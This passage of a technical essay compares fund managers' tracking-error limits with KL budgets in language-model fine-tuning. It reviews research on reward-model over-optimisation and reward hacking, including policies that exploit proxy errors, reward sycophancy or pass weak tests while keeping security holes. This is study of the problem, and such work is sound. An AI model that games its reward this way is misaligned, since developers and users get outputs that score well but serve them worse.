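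The two sides disagree less than the word "hype" suggests. Michaud's 1989 paper also defended optimisers that used constraints and prior knowledge, and neither side recommends feeding raw short-term averages into an unconstrained optimiser. The closest equivalent for developers would be optimising a policy, without a KL limit, against a reward model fitted to few comparisons.

### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

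Gao and colleagues ran the corresponding test for language models. Collecting human judgements throughout training was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons it had labelled. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against these proxies, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and tracked both rewards.

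True reward rose and then fell. The paper fits one curve to each method, with d standing for √KL. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. The fitted curves come from the paper, and the other rows follow by simple algebra.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·ln d) |
| Value of d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
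| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| Share of peak gain at a quarter of the peak's KL | 75% | 85% |
| Share of peak gain at four times the peak's KL | 0% | 61% |

In the last two rows, a budget four times too small loses much less than one four times too large, under either curve. This matters when choosing a budget without knowing where the peak is.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to about 6 nats, and it then predicted results up to 10 nats. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right close to the reference, where its slope becomes infinite. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so true reward reached a higher peak, at a larger KL. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their true reward peaked at almost the same KL as with smaller policies.

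Individual prompts varied a lot around the averages. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a true reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a passage about tornadoes, with a higher proxy reward but a true reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, with a true reward of 0.55. The synthetic judge scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", so even the "true" reward in this experiment was a rough stand-in for human judgement.

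Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty. At any given KL, runs with the penalty had higher proxy reward than runs without it, but no higher true reward. The penalty worked like stopping early, although they warned that this might depend on their training settings. If the result holds generally, developers can enforce a KL budget with a penalty or by ending the run and get the same true reward.

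### What later experiments changed

Overoptimisation also affects methods such as *Direct Preference Optimization*, which have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also described how often GPT-4 preferred these policies' answers. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't determine the exact shape.

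The 2022 experiment had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation s. A policy with a budget of K nats, trained on M comparisons, can gain at most

s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

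where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, this is the familiar limit of s · t. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra distance can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons therefore support only about 2.3 more nats. Nobody can read p off a dataset, so the formula describes how a budget should grow and doesn't give its size. It also sets a ceiling on the gain without predicting that true reward will fall.

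The rule was tested with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the synthetic judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the highest true reward under best-of-n followed the square root of ln M, with an R² of 0.992. A fit to ln M was almost as good, at 0.990, but a fit proportional to M reached only 0.571. The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels. It has not been tested on human preferences.

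In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested whether the reference policy is needed by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which needs no reference. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate that suited training with a KL penalty, all the models with the bonus soon over-optimised. The 2.8-billion model did so even at a rate 20 times lower. The smaller and larger models were stable at lower rates, but for the smallest, removing the bonus worked about as well. Each setting was run only once, so the odd result for the middle size may be chance. Still, the experiment suggests that staying near a reference helps prevent over-optimisation in cases where rewarding variety does not. This is compatible with the 2022 finding, which concerned runs at the same KL.

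### How many times true reward can turn

Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove that the rise and fall had to happen. They describe each response by its proxy rank u, the same 0-to-1 position used to derive the KL formula for best-of-n. They assume that true reward is bounded and that increasing one setting, such as n in best-of-n, steadily shifts probability towards higher ranks. Their theorem is that expected true reward then either moves in one direction as the setting increases or changes direction exactly once.

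This leaves four cases: true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (what they call reward hacking), or fall and then rise (reward grokking).

Their toy example of reward hacking has an exact solution. True reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so it peaks at about the 92nd percentile of proxy scores and drops to zero at the top. Scaled so that its maximum is 1, true reward averages 0.19 for a single draw. It averages 0.68 for both best-of-12 and best-of-13, at about 1.6 nats of KL divergence, and 0.32 for best-of-80, at 3.4 nats.

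As stated, however, the theorem is wrong. Its proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n. In an original counterexample, the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for those above the 99th, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward of best-of-n then changes direction twice as n grows, rising from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.63 at n = 3, falling to 0.29 at n = 25, and climbing above 0.9 by n = 300.

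*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that holds. As n grows, the true reward from best-of-n changes direction no more often than a plot of average true reward against proxy rank does. The single peak is therefore guaranteed when that plot has a single peak, as in the toy example. Without that condition, developers who see true reward start to fall can't rule out a later recovery.

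Khalaf and colleagues distinguish their four cases by the slope of the same plot at its two ends. The slope at the top shows whether true reward rises or falls at very large n. But the effect of the first small step away from the reference depends on the covariance between true reward and the logarithm of proxy rank, which is calculated over the whole plot.

In the first of two experiments, a Pythia model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores served as the true reward. The researchers made the proxy by reversing the order of the top 5% to 20% of responses and leaving the other scores unchanged. True reward under best-of-n rose and then fell, which the reversal guaranteed. When only the top 5% were reversed, a softer rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring responses, and that was tuned to the true reward, achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from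 roughly n = 50.

In the second experiment, the errors arose naturally. The researchers trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels reversed. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking appeared in some runs, and stopping at the right n avoided the loss. HedgeTune, their procedure for finding that n, requires a sample of true rewards.

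Gui and colleagues looked for the same pattern in stronger models, using 65 combinations of task and reward model on public data, with 32 responses per prompt and answers that a program could check. Clear downturns were rare, and all were in code generation. But best-of-32 uses only 2.5 nats of KL, so the result is weak evidence about larger budgets.

A reward model called Tulu showed no clear fall in accuracy on a set of mathematics problems when it scored each question and answer together. When it scored the answers alone, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256. Most of the fall disappeared when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual conversation format. This suggests that the unfamiliar format caused the fall more than the missing question did.

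### Which errors make true reward fall

A proxy's reliability determines how much of the gain is real, but whether true reward will fall depends on where the errors are. Gui and colleagues proved that independent Gaussian noise of equal size everywhere never produces a peak in true reward under best-of-n, whatever the distribution of true rewards. Gao and colleagues drew the same conclusion for normally distributed true rewards, so they attributed the downturn in their experiment mainly to reward models failing on unfamiliar responses. Independent errors can produce a peak if extreme errors are common enough, which a later section covers.

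Gaussian errors can also produce a peak if they are larger for some responses than for others. Suppose a reference policy gives careful answers 70% of the time and guesses 30%. Careful answers have a true reward of 1 and guesses 0. The reward model's scores are right on average for both, but its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on careful answers and 1 on guesses. The figures below are original calculations from the formula for the tilted reference.

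| β | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| 0.375 | 1.69 | 1.97 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 7.01 | 3.52 | 0.24 |

At first the policy moves towards careful answers, because they score higher on average. As β shrinks, only the highest scores matter, and most of those belong to guesses that the reward model has badly overestimated. Gui and colleagues proved that best-of-n eventually selects the responses with the largest error variance, even if they are worse than a random draw. In one of their failing simulations, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so high accuracy does not rule out this failure.

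In practice, errors often grow because the policy starts producing responses unlike the ones people compared. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. The usual argument for a KL penalty applies most directly to these errors, provided the training comparisons came from the reference policy or a similar one.

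A limit also helps when proxy and true reward differ only among the very highest scores. Best-of-16, at 1.8 nats, returns a response from the top 0.1% of scores only 1.6% of the time, so errors in that range hardly affect it. Best-of-1,000, at 5.9 nats, returns one 63% of the time, so a test at n = 16 can't show that n = 1,000 is safe.

In reinforcement learning, the effect of a reward error also depends on how probable the affected responses are. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient methods, in which a response affects training in proportion to its current probability. It proves, in a simplified model with one prompt, that errors on very improbable responses have little effect unless training goes on for a long time. A short run therefore gives some of the protection of a KL limit. The paper also finds that some errors help. Training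 can stall on a common, mediocre answer, and a proxy that scores this answer too low lets the policy move on to better ones. Measures of reward-model accuracy that accounted for these different effects usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

A KL limit does little good in two extreme cases. If the proxy's error is Gaussian, independent and equally large everywhere, true reward is still rising when the policy reaches the limit, so the limit only reduces the gain. If the proxy is wrong about answers that the reference policy already gives often, as when it rewards the sycophancy that Shapira and colleagues studied, true reward can fall from the first step. A tight budget then reduces the loss, but the reference is still the best policy.

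## Choosing the reference, and deciding whether to bind the policy to it

A KL budget limits how far a policy moves from its reference, but it can't correct faults in the reference. Fund managers have the same problem with benchmarks. Richard Roll, a financial economist, worked out the mathematics of this problem in 1992, and most of his result also applies to language models.

### A fund inherits the faults of its benchmark

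Suppose a manager wants to beat the benchmark by an expected g a year with as little tracking error as possible. Write μ for the stocks' expected returns and 1 for a vector of ones. The manager's problem is to

minimise  xᵀΣx,  subject to  μ · x = g  and  1 · x = 0

The standard method of Lagrange multipliers gives

x = (g / I²) · Σ⁻¹(μ − m1),  where I² = (μ − m1)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − m1)

Here m is the expected return of the portfolio with the lowest possible variance, and I is the information ratio. The benchmark's weights don't appear in the answer, so two managers with the same forecasts and target make the same trades, even if one starts from a well-diversified index and the other from a badly concentrated one.

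The efficient frontier is the set of portfolios with the lowest variance for each expected return. Palomba and Riccetti (2013), in *Asset Management with TEV and VaR Constraints*, restate the consequence that the portfolios that minimise tracking error form a copy of that frontier, with the benchmark's excess variance added at every point.

Suppose the three stocks from the earlier example have expected returns of 4%, 6% and 8% a year, and the index puts 10% in the first, 70% in the second and 20% in the third. The index has an expected return of 6.2% and a volatility of 17.5%, but a better-spread portfolio could have the same expected return with a volatility of 16.4%. A manager with a tracking-error limit of 2% moves 10% of the fund from the first stock to the third, and would make the same trade if the index held the stocks in equal parts. The trade raises the expected return to 6.6% but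 doesn't change the 70% holding that makes the index inefficient.

The result applies to managers who maximise expected return. A manager who maximises alpha instead sells some of an oversized benchmark holding, because alpha leaves out the return that comes from exposure to the benchmark. Lucchetti, Nicolau and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Tracking Error Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Active Portfolio Management*, credit Alexander and Baptista with a strategy of this kind, which minimises tracking error for a given alpha.

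Jorion's remedy was to limit total volatility as well. He showed in 2003 that portfolios with a given tracking error lie within an ellipse on a plot of expected return against variance. The next table applies his formulas to the example.

| Portfolio | Share in the 6% stock | Expected return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 70% | 6.20% | 17.5% |
| Highest return at 2% tracking error | 70% | 6.60% | 17.8% |
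| The same, with volatility capped at the index's | 66% | 6.58% | 17.5% |
| Lowest volatility at 2% tracking error | 59% | 6.14% | 16.9% |

The cap lowers return by 0.02 percentage points and volatility by more than 0.2 points. The ellipse is flat near its top, so a small loss of return there allows a much larger fall in risk. The cap also makes the manager sell some of the oversized holding.

The two limits can conflict. In the example, no portfolio with a tracking error of 2% has a volatility below 16.9%, so a client who demanded 16.5% would have to relax one limit. The manager would need a tracking error of 6.4% to reach the least volatile portfolio. With a poor benchmark, a tighter tracking-error limit can therefore keep the fund's total risk high. Palomba and Riccetti describe the same conflict between tracking error and value at risk, the loss that a fund should exceed only with a small,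 stated probability.

### A policy inherits the faults of its reference

The counterpart of Roll's result follows from the formula for the tilted reference. Dividing by π₀(y) and taking logarithms gives

ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) = r(y)/β − ln Z

The algebra is standard, but the comparison with Roll is original. The reference affects the right-hand side only through Z, which is the same for every response to a prompt. Two responses with equal rewards therefore have the same relative odds as under the reference, whatever the value of β.

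Suppose a coding model's reward is 1 when a program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The reference solves 20% of tasks, and a third of its working programs contain a security hole that the tests don't detect. After tuning, a third of the working programs still contain the hole, but if the tuned model solves nearly every task, insecure working programs rise from about 7% to 33% of all responses. A fault that raises the score would become even more common.

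The analogy with Roll is looser here because σ, the spread of proxy rewards, depends on the reference, whereas a manager's information ratio doesn't depend on the benchmark. Suppose one reference has normally distributed rewards with a mean of 0 and a σ of 1, and a more polished one has a mean of 1 and a σ of 0.5. Tuning from the polished reference gives the higher expected reward until both policies are 2 nats from their references, when both reach an expected reward of 2. Beyond that, tuning from the more varied reference gives the higher reward. A developer with a small KL budget should therefore start from the polished reference, and one with a large budget may prefer the more varied one, provided that the rewards are accurate.

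Jorion's remedy also has a counterpart, which is to limit harm directly as well as limiting distance. Let c(y) be the harm, or cost, of a response, and require its average to stay below some level. The best policy is then

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp((r(y) − λc(y)) / β) / Z

where λ is a multiplier that developers raise when the average cost is too high and lower when there is room to spare. Lambert notes that researchers in reinforcement learning have used standard engineering controllers to adjust such multipliers.

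In the bread example, a policy with a budget of 0.32 nats and no other limit gives the wrong answer, C, 53% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.29. If a fact-checker recognises C and the developers forbid it, removing C uses 0.22 nats of the budget, and the other 0.10 nats can shift the policy from the vague answer to the useful one. The expected true reward rises to 0.60. The proxy reward is also 0.60, below the reference's 0.70, so a developer who watched only the proxy would conclude that tuning had failed.

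A fund manager can compute total volatility from the covariance matrix Σ already in use, whereas developers need a detector for each fault they want to limit. Each detector is another proxy whose errors an optimiser can exploit, and it helps only if it contains information that the reward lacks.

An absolute limit usually uses little of the KL budget. Cutting a fault from a share p of responses to a share q takes at least q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) nats. For a cut from 1% to 0.1%, the minimum is 0.007 nats. Removing a fault that affects 90% of responses takes at least 2.3 nats, and the developers should probably look for another reference instead.

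### Replacing the reference during training

When developers reset the reference during training, the penalty measures distance from a recent policy instead of the starting one. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, make a theoretical case for resetting. They measure a model's coverage by how many attempts, on average, it needs to produce a response with the highest possible reward. In their constructed example, the starting model needs at most six, but REINFORCE, the basic method that the popular algorithms PPO and GRPO build on, drives the probability of the best response almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. Training then stalls for an exponentially long time.

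A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this. Developers must set β very low to let the policy come close to the maximum reward, and a penalty that weak has little effect until the policy has almost stopped producing the best response. With resets, they can use a strong penalty in every round, which protects rare good responses, and the policy can still move far from the starting model over many rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that this works for simplified models that learn only how to weight fixed features. They report that ProRL and DeepSeek use resets.

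The theory measures policies by the reward used in training, so it doesn't cover errors in that reward. The effect of an error compounds from round to round. With β = 2, scoring a response one point too high multiplies its odds by 1.6 in each round, and by 55 over eight rounds.

In the experiments described earlier, resets produced higher true rewards than an equivalent lower β. Resets may therefore improve the path training takes, but they remove the cap on the policy's total distance from the original. A fund manager who could reset the benchmark to the fund's own holdings every quarter would almost never breach a tracking-error limit. Clients therefore set the benchmark themselves, as the board of CalPERS, California's public pension fund, does with its reference portfolio. Developers can get the benefits of resets and keep the cap by measuring the penalty from the recent policy and enforcing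 a separate KL limit from the original one.

### Recipes that drop the penalty

By 2026, several well-known training recipes had no penalty on distance from the starting model. Most train on tasks where a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, explains that its developers removed the KL term from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". The objective for training the model as an agent that carries out long tasks with tools also has no KL term.

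Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model introduced in *Kimi K3* (2026), have no KL penalty and no reference policy. Huang and colleagues, however, say the method behind Kimi K1.5 and K2 implicitly keeps each update near a reference and keeps renewing that reference. Both accounts can be right if Lambert means a fixed reference. In either case, nothing keeps the final model near the starting one.

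*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to work in a computer terminal. Lambert, a co-author, explains that a small KL penalty made collapses in training less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero. He gives no figures for this trade-off, so other developers can't tell how much reward they would give up for the extra stability.

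These recipes do limit a different distance, the one between the probabilities used to generate responses and those used to compute updates. Developers usually run these two steps in separate programs, and small numerical differences lead the programs to assign different probabilities to the same token. In asynchronous training, the program that generates responses may also be running an older version of the model. The errors build up over long tasks. Lambert says that instability in the TMax runs increased beyond ten turns and did not appear below five.

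GLM-5's developers leave a token out of the update if its probability under one program is more than twice its probability under the other. TMax's rule instead uses an estimate of total variation, which for a single token is the absolute difference between the two probabilities. The GLM-5 rule drops a token whose probability differs between the programs by a tiny amount, such as 0.0001 against 0.0003, but keeps one with a large difference, such as 0.9 against 0.6.

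Neither rule limits the total distance from the starting model, but small steps may still help against over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues noticed in 2022 that PPO's built-in limit on each step seemed to produce less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why. These methods also did not make the TMax runs reliably stable. Ivison and colleagues found that runs often collapsed after 300 steps, and that fixing faults in the computing infrastructure could determine whether a run collapsed then or trained smoothly to 1,000 steps.

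Other recipes keep a penalty. Open-instruct, the public training code that TMax extends, has a fixed β of 0.05, according to Lambert. The agent-training method in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) penalises KL from the policy as it stood at the start of each phase, and its trainer also measures that KL after every update.

The argument for dropping the penalty depends on the reward being accurate. Lambert argues that rewards from programs that check solutions are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. This is plausible, but the programs have faults too. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to audit their automatically generated tasks. The audit flagged 76% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 11% as giving away the answer. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% on the test set Terminal-Bench Lite after training on the repaired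 tasks, compared with 59.8% after training on the unrepaired ones.

When the reward is learned, Çağatan and Akgün's summarisation experiments support keeping the penalty. Their models were fairly small, so the results don't establish how strong the penalty should be for a large model.

GLM-5's developers also return to earlier models in the last stage of training, using checkpoints from previous stages as teachers to recover skills that later stages have eroded. Each teacher is used on prompts from its own training set. The update rewards the model for each token according to the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's own. Averaged over the model's responses, this log ratio equals the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher. So the recipe drops the penalty during reasoning training and later pulls the model towards several references, one for each set of skills.

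### Distance and forgetting

The earlier figure, that KL can account for 96% of a model's forgetting, comes from *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025). They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, then tested them on the new task and on unrelated abilities such as general knowledge and coding.

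Reinforcement learning preserved the old abilities much better at equal performance on the new task. These runs had no KL penalty, so something else about reinforcement learning must explain the difference. The researchers tested four training methods on the science task. The two that trained the model on its own responses moved it less in KL and caused less forgetting. Whether a method also used wrong answers made little difference.

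The fit of R² = 0.96 comes from a much smaller experiment. The researchers trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothes and to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothes. A quadratic function of the KL measured on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in that loss, compared with 71% for the language models.

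Their KL runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, but the usual direction did almost as well in the small experiment, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of change in the network's weights did worse, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

Another test supports the view that distance itself matters. For the digit task, the researchers calculated the labels that allow perfect accuracy with the least KL from the starting network, and supervised training on them caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The study doesn't explain why a large KL on a new task damages old skills, or cover frontier-sized models. It also can't show that a penalty would reduce forgetting, because it never varied one.

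A theorem in *RL's Razor* helps explain why some unpenalised runs stay close to where they began. If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, the nearest policy that is always correct is the starting model restricted to its correct responses. That policy is ln(1/p) nats away, where p is the starting model's success rate. A model that succeeds 20% of the time needs to move only 1.6 nats, and one that succeeds 1% of the time needs to move 4.6.

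Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradient methods reach this nearest policy. But ordinary gradient steps tend to raise the probability of the more common of two correct answers faster than that of the rarer one, which moves the policy further from the reference than necessary. A learned reward has no such stopping point, because some responses can always score a little higher.

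Ivison and colleagues offer some reassurance that a model trained without a KL penalty won't forget its other skills. Their 9-billion-parameter model, trained only on terminal tasks, improved from 72% to 93% on AIME mathematics competition problems when it could use the terminal. But mathematics with a terminal is close to what the model practised, so the result doesn't show whether it became worse at, say, conversation or refusing harmful requests.

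### The cost of staying too close

Closet indexers are funds that charge for active management while nearly copying an index. In 2009 Martijn Cremers and Antti Petajisto proposed detecting them with active share, which is half the sum of the absolute active weights. It ranges from 0% for a perfect index fund to 100% for a fund that has no holdings in common with its index. They found that the US funds with the lowest active share trailed their benchmarks after fees, while those with the highest beat theirs. Researchers at AQR, an asset manager, replied that much of the gap came from differences between the benchmarks. Whether or not high active share predicts skill, a fund that hardly differs from its index can't earn back a high fee.

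Suppose a fund has an information ratio of 0.2 before fees and charges 0.8 percentage points a year more than an index fund. It needs a tracking error of 4% to break even with the index fund on average. With a tracking error of 1%, its investors should expect to trail the index fund by 0.6 points a year, even though the manager has skill.

In 2016 the European Securities and Markets Authority estimated that 5% to 15% of the European equity funds it had studied might be closet indexers. In 2020 Norway's Supreme Court ordered the fund manager DNB to pay about 350 million kroner to some 180,000 investors who had paid for active management they did not receive.

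A language model's developers pay for comparisons, computing and testing, and a smaller KL budget doesn't reduce those costs. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that holding a policy near a reference can suppress improvements along with harmful changes. With a reliability of one half, a budget of 0.01 nats allows a true gain of only 0.07 proxy standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for a budget of 2 nats.

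Active share can also be computed for policies, by using probabilities in place of portfolio weights. The result is total variation, which TMax uses in its rule for dropping tokens. A standard inequality limits total variation to the square root of half the KL, so a policy 0.01 nats from its reference has an active share of at most about 7%. A change that small can still be worth making if it targets a particular fault. For example, cutting a harmful behaviour from 1% of responses to 0.1% can be done within 0.01 nats.

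## Setting the size of the budget from the quality of the signal

The more accurate a signal is, the further a policy should move from its reference to follow it. Fund managers have formulas for calculating the best tracking error from the accuracy of their forecasts, and much of the algebra also applies to KL budgets. The formulas below use a single reliability figure for all responses, although in practice some responses are harder to score than others.

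### Skill and breadth

Managers often begin with a score for each stock, on a scale where the scores average zero and have a standard deviation of one. A rule from the investment researcher Richard Grinold turns scores into alphas. As Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2006), in *The Fundamental Law of Active Portfolio Management*, restate it,

alpha = volatility × information coefficient × score

Volatility here covers only the part of a stock's return that market movements don't explain. The information coefficient is the correlation the manager expects between scores and later returns. A stock with a volatility of 20% a year and a score of 2 has an alpha of 2% a year if the information coefficient is 0.05. A manager who treated the score as a perfect predictor would use a coefficient of 1 and forecast an alpha of 40%.

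A coefficient of 0.05 is a slight edge. If scores and returns are normally distributed, the manager picks the better of two stocks 51.6% of the time. The edge can still pay if the manager uses it often enough, as Grinold's fundamental law of active management describes:

information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth

The information ratio equals the information coefficient times the square root of breadth, the number of independent bets. For independent stocks, the squared information ratio is the sum of each stock's squared alpha divided by its squared volatility. Under Grinold's rule for alphas, each term is the squared information coefficient times the squared score. The squared scores average one, so the sum is the squared coefficient times the number of stocks. With a coefficient of 0.05 and 100 bets, the information ratio is 0.5. The best tracking error is the information ratio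 divided by γ, so a manager with half the information coefficient and the same breadth and γ should use half the tracking error.

The law gives an upper limit on the information ratio, because real funds face restrictions. Clarke and colleagues applied it to 21 national stock markets, assuming an information coefficient of 0.1 and a tracking error of 1% a month. Without restrictions, the information ratio would have been 0.45 a month. Ruling out short sales and capping each active weight at 20 percentage points cut it to 0.30. The ratio of the two figures, 0.67, is the transfer coefficient, and the best tracking error falls in the same proportion.

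The scores in this example were random numbers, so the real skill was zero. In the test month, September 2004, their correlation with returns was still 0.068, and the portfolio beat its benchmark by 0.41 percentage points. With 21 markets, chance often produces correlations of 0.2 in either direction, so one month of returns isn't enough to distinguish a coefficient of 0.1 from no skill.

Skill can also vary over time. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* recommends estimating the information ratio as the average information coefficient divided by its standard deviation. With 400 independent bets and an average coefficient of 0.05, the fundamental law gives a ratio of 1 per period. That figure assumes the coefficient fluctuates only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If variation in the manager's skill raises the standard deviation to 0.1, the ratio falls to 0.5. *The fundamental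 law of active management* (Ding and Martin, 2017) builds this variation into the law.

### Scaling down an estimated portfolio

Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied an investor who has to estimate expected returns from past data. The investor divides money between cash and N risky assets, so cash takes the place of the benchmark and the Sharpe ratio takes the place of the information ratio. The usual method, the plug-in portfolio, treats the estimates as if they were the true values. Kan and Zhou asked what share of this portfolio the investor should actually hold. If the covariances are known, the answer is

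θ² / (θ² + N/T)

where θ is the highest monthly Sharpe ratio that the assets offer and T is the number of months of data. Estimation error adds N/T, on average, to the squared Sharpe ratio that the investor measures. The fraction is therefore the part of the apparent opportunity that is real, which makes it a reliability.

With a squared Sharpe ratio of 0.04, 25 assets (N) and 120 months of data (T), the investor should hold 16% of the plug-in portfolio. Allowing for errors in the estimated covariances multiplies that share by (T − N − 1)(T − N − 4) / (T(T − 2)), which is 0.60 here, and reduces it to just under 10%.

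Ignoring the correction is costly. By Kan and Zhou's formulas, perfect knowledge of expected returns would be worth 0.67% a month in riskless return to an investor who has a risk aversion of 3 and knows the covariances. For the same investor, the full plug-in portfolio is worth −2.8% a month, and holding 16% of it is worth 0.11%. The full portfolio breaks even with cash when θ² equals N/T, the point derived earlier, where the reliability is one half.

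But the investor doesn't know θ, and the obvious estimate is biased. In this example, the squared Sharpe ratio measured from the data would average 0.32, eight times the true figure. An investor who put 0.32 into the formula would hold 61% of the plug-in portfolio, almost four times the right amount. Kan and Zhou use an estimator that corrects most of this bias. They also show that an upper limit on θ is enough to improve on a portfolio that allows only for errors in the covariances.

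Developers face the same bias if they judge a reward model on the comparisons that trained it. They need to estimate its reliability from responses outside its training data.

### The same correction for a language model

The following derivation is original. Let the proxy reward equal the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, and let the true reward be normally distributed with standard deviation s. The proxy's standard deviation σ is then s/ρ. As before, the best policy's true gain at distance t is ρ²σt, which equals ρst.

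Suppose that distance also has a real cost of c·t²/2, which the true reward doesn't include. Since t²/2 is the KL divergence, c is a price in points of true reward per nat. The net gain is

ρst − c·t²/2

and it is largest at t = ρs/c.

Under Grinold's rule, adapted to responses, the best estimate of how far a response's true reward lies above average is s times ρ times its standardised proxy score. Here s is the spread of true rewards, which replaces volatility, and ρ is the information coefficient. Breadth has no effect if the KL budget is an average per prompt, because adding similar prompts changes neither the average gain nor the average KL.

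An optimiser that treats the proxy as the true reward calculates an expected gain of σt and moves to t = σ/c. This is 1/ρ² times as far as it should move, and takes 1/ρ⁴ times as much KL as it should use. The table uses s = 1 and c = 0.5. Its second column gives the share of response pairs that the proxy ranks correctly, which is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π under these assumptions.

| Reliability ρ² | Pairs ranked correctly | Best KL (nats) | Net gain | KL when trusting the proxy | Net gain |
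|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 1.8 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 82% | 1.4 | 0.70 | 2.9 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 68% | 0.6 | 0.30 | 6.7 | −1.33 |

The best KL is proportional to the proxy's reliability. The trusting optimiser instead moves further from the reference as the proxy becomes less reliable, because noise widens the spread of scores. At a reliability of one half, it uses four times the best KL and its net gain falls to zero, the same break-even point as Kan and Zhou's.

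The estimate of reliability doesn't have to be very precise. A policy that goes k times the best distance gets k(2 − k) of the best net gain, so a policy that goes 20% too far, or 20% less than it should, loses 4% of that gain.

Developers can make the correction by multiplying the rewards by ρ² and setting β to c, or by leaving the rewards alone and setting β to c/ρ². Both give the same policy, the tilted reference π₀ · exp(ρ²r/c) / Z. In the example with a reliability of one half, the second method raises β from 0.5 to 1. Some training code rescales rewards to a fixed spread, which undoes the first correction, so developers who use such code have to adjust β.

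The multiplier is ρ² only if the proxy is on the same scale as the true reward, and a reward model's scale is often arbitrary. In general, it is the slope from regressing true rewards on proxy rewards, using responses to the same prompt.

A training method that changes the policy in ways unrelated to reward should have a smaller budget if those changes are as harmful as the rest. With a transfer coefficient of 0.5, the best t halves and the best KL falls to a quarter. If the unrelated changes are harmless, such as a drift in phrasing, developers can increase the budget by the KL those changes add.

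### The cost must be real

This calculation depends on the cost c. Without it, independent noise gives no reason to stop moving away from the reference policy. The penalty coefficient β is not such a cost, because developers choose it. Using a customary β in place of c produces a budget that reflects only the custom.

Funds pay trading costs when they change their holdings. *Turnover-Adjusted Information Ratio* (2021) adds these costs and variation in the information coefficient to the fundamental law. It shows that the information ratio is always lower when trading costs are included.

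For a language model, the clearest candidate is the loss of abilities that the reward doesn't measure. One way to estimate c is to train several policies to different distances from the reference, test each on those abilities, and find how much performance falls per nat. The developers then have to convert this loss into points of true reward. If accuracy on older tasks falls by 2 percentage points per nat, and the developers would give up 0.1 points of true reward to avoid each percentage point, then c is 0.2. The exchange rate is a judgement about priorities, much as γ is for a fund's client.

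The estimate should exclude any harm already included in the true reward, or the budget will account for it twice. It should also be measured at KL distances near the likely budget, because losses may not grow in proportion to KL.

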